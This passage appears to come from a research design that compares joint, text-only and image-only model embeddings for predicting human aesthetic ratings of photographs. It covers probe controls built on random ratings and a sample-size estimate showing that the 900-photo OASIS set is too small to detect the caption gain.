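The comparison between the joint and text-only models on identical descriptions bears most directly on the original question. If the joint model predicts the ratings better even when the descriptions contain no evaluative words, it has learned something about evaluation from pictures that it did not learn from text. If the text-only model given 500 words of description predicts as well as the joint model given the pictures, good descriptions are enough. If the image-only model predicts as well as the joint model on pictures at every size, captions are unnecessary for predicting these ratings.

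The researchers would fit every probe the same way and test it on kinds of pictures not used in the fitting. They should also fit probes to made-up ratings that assign random values to subjects, such as high marks for spiders and low ones for sunsets. If a probe needs far fewer examples to learn the real ratings than the made-up ones, the embedding was already organised by something close to how people value pictures. Zero-shot scores from the joint and text-only models would then show whether it also places what people like above what they dislike.

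Detecting a gain as small as the one from captions would require a test set larger than OASIS. With 900 photographs and two models that each explain about 60% of the variance, the 95% margin of error on the difference in explained variance is roughly 0.02, even if the sampling errors in the two scores correlate at 0.9. That is about twice the gain of 0.0098 from captions alone for beauty in the matched models. About 3,000 photographs would reduce the margin to 0.01.
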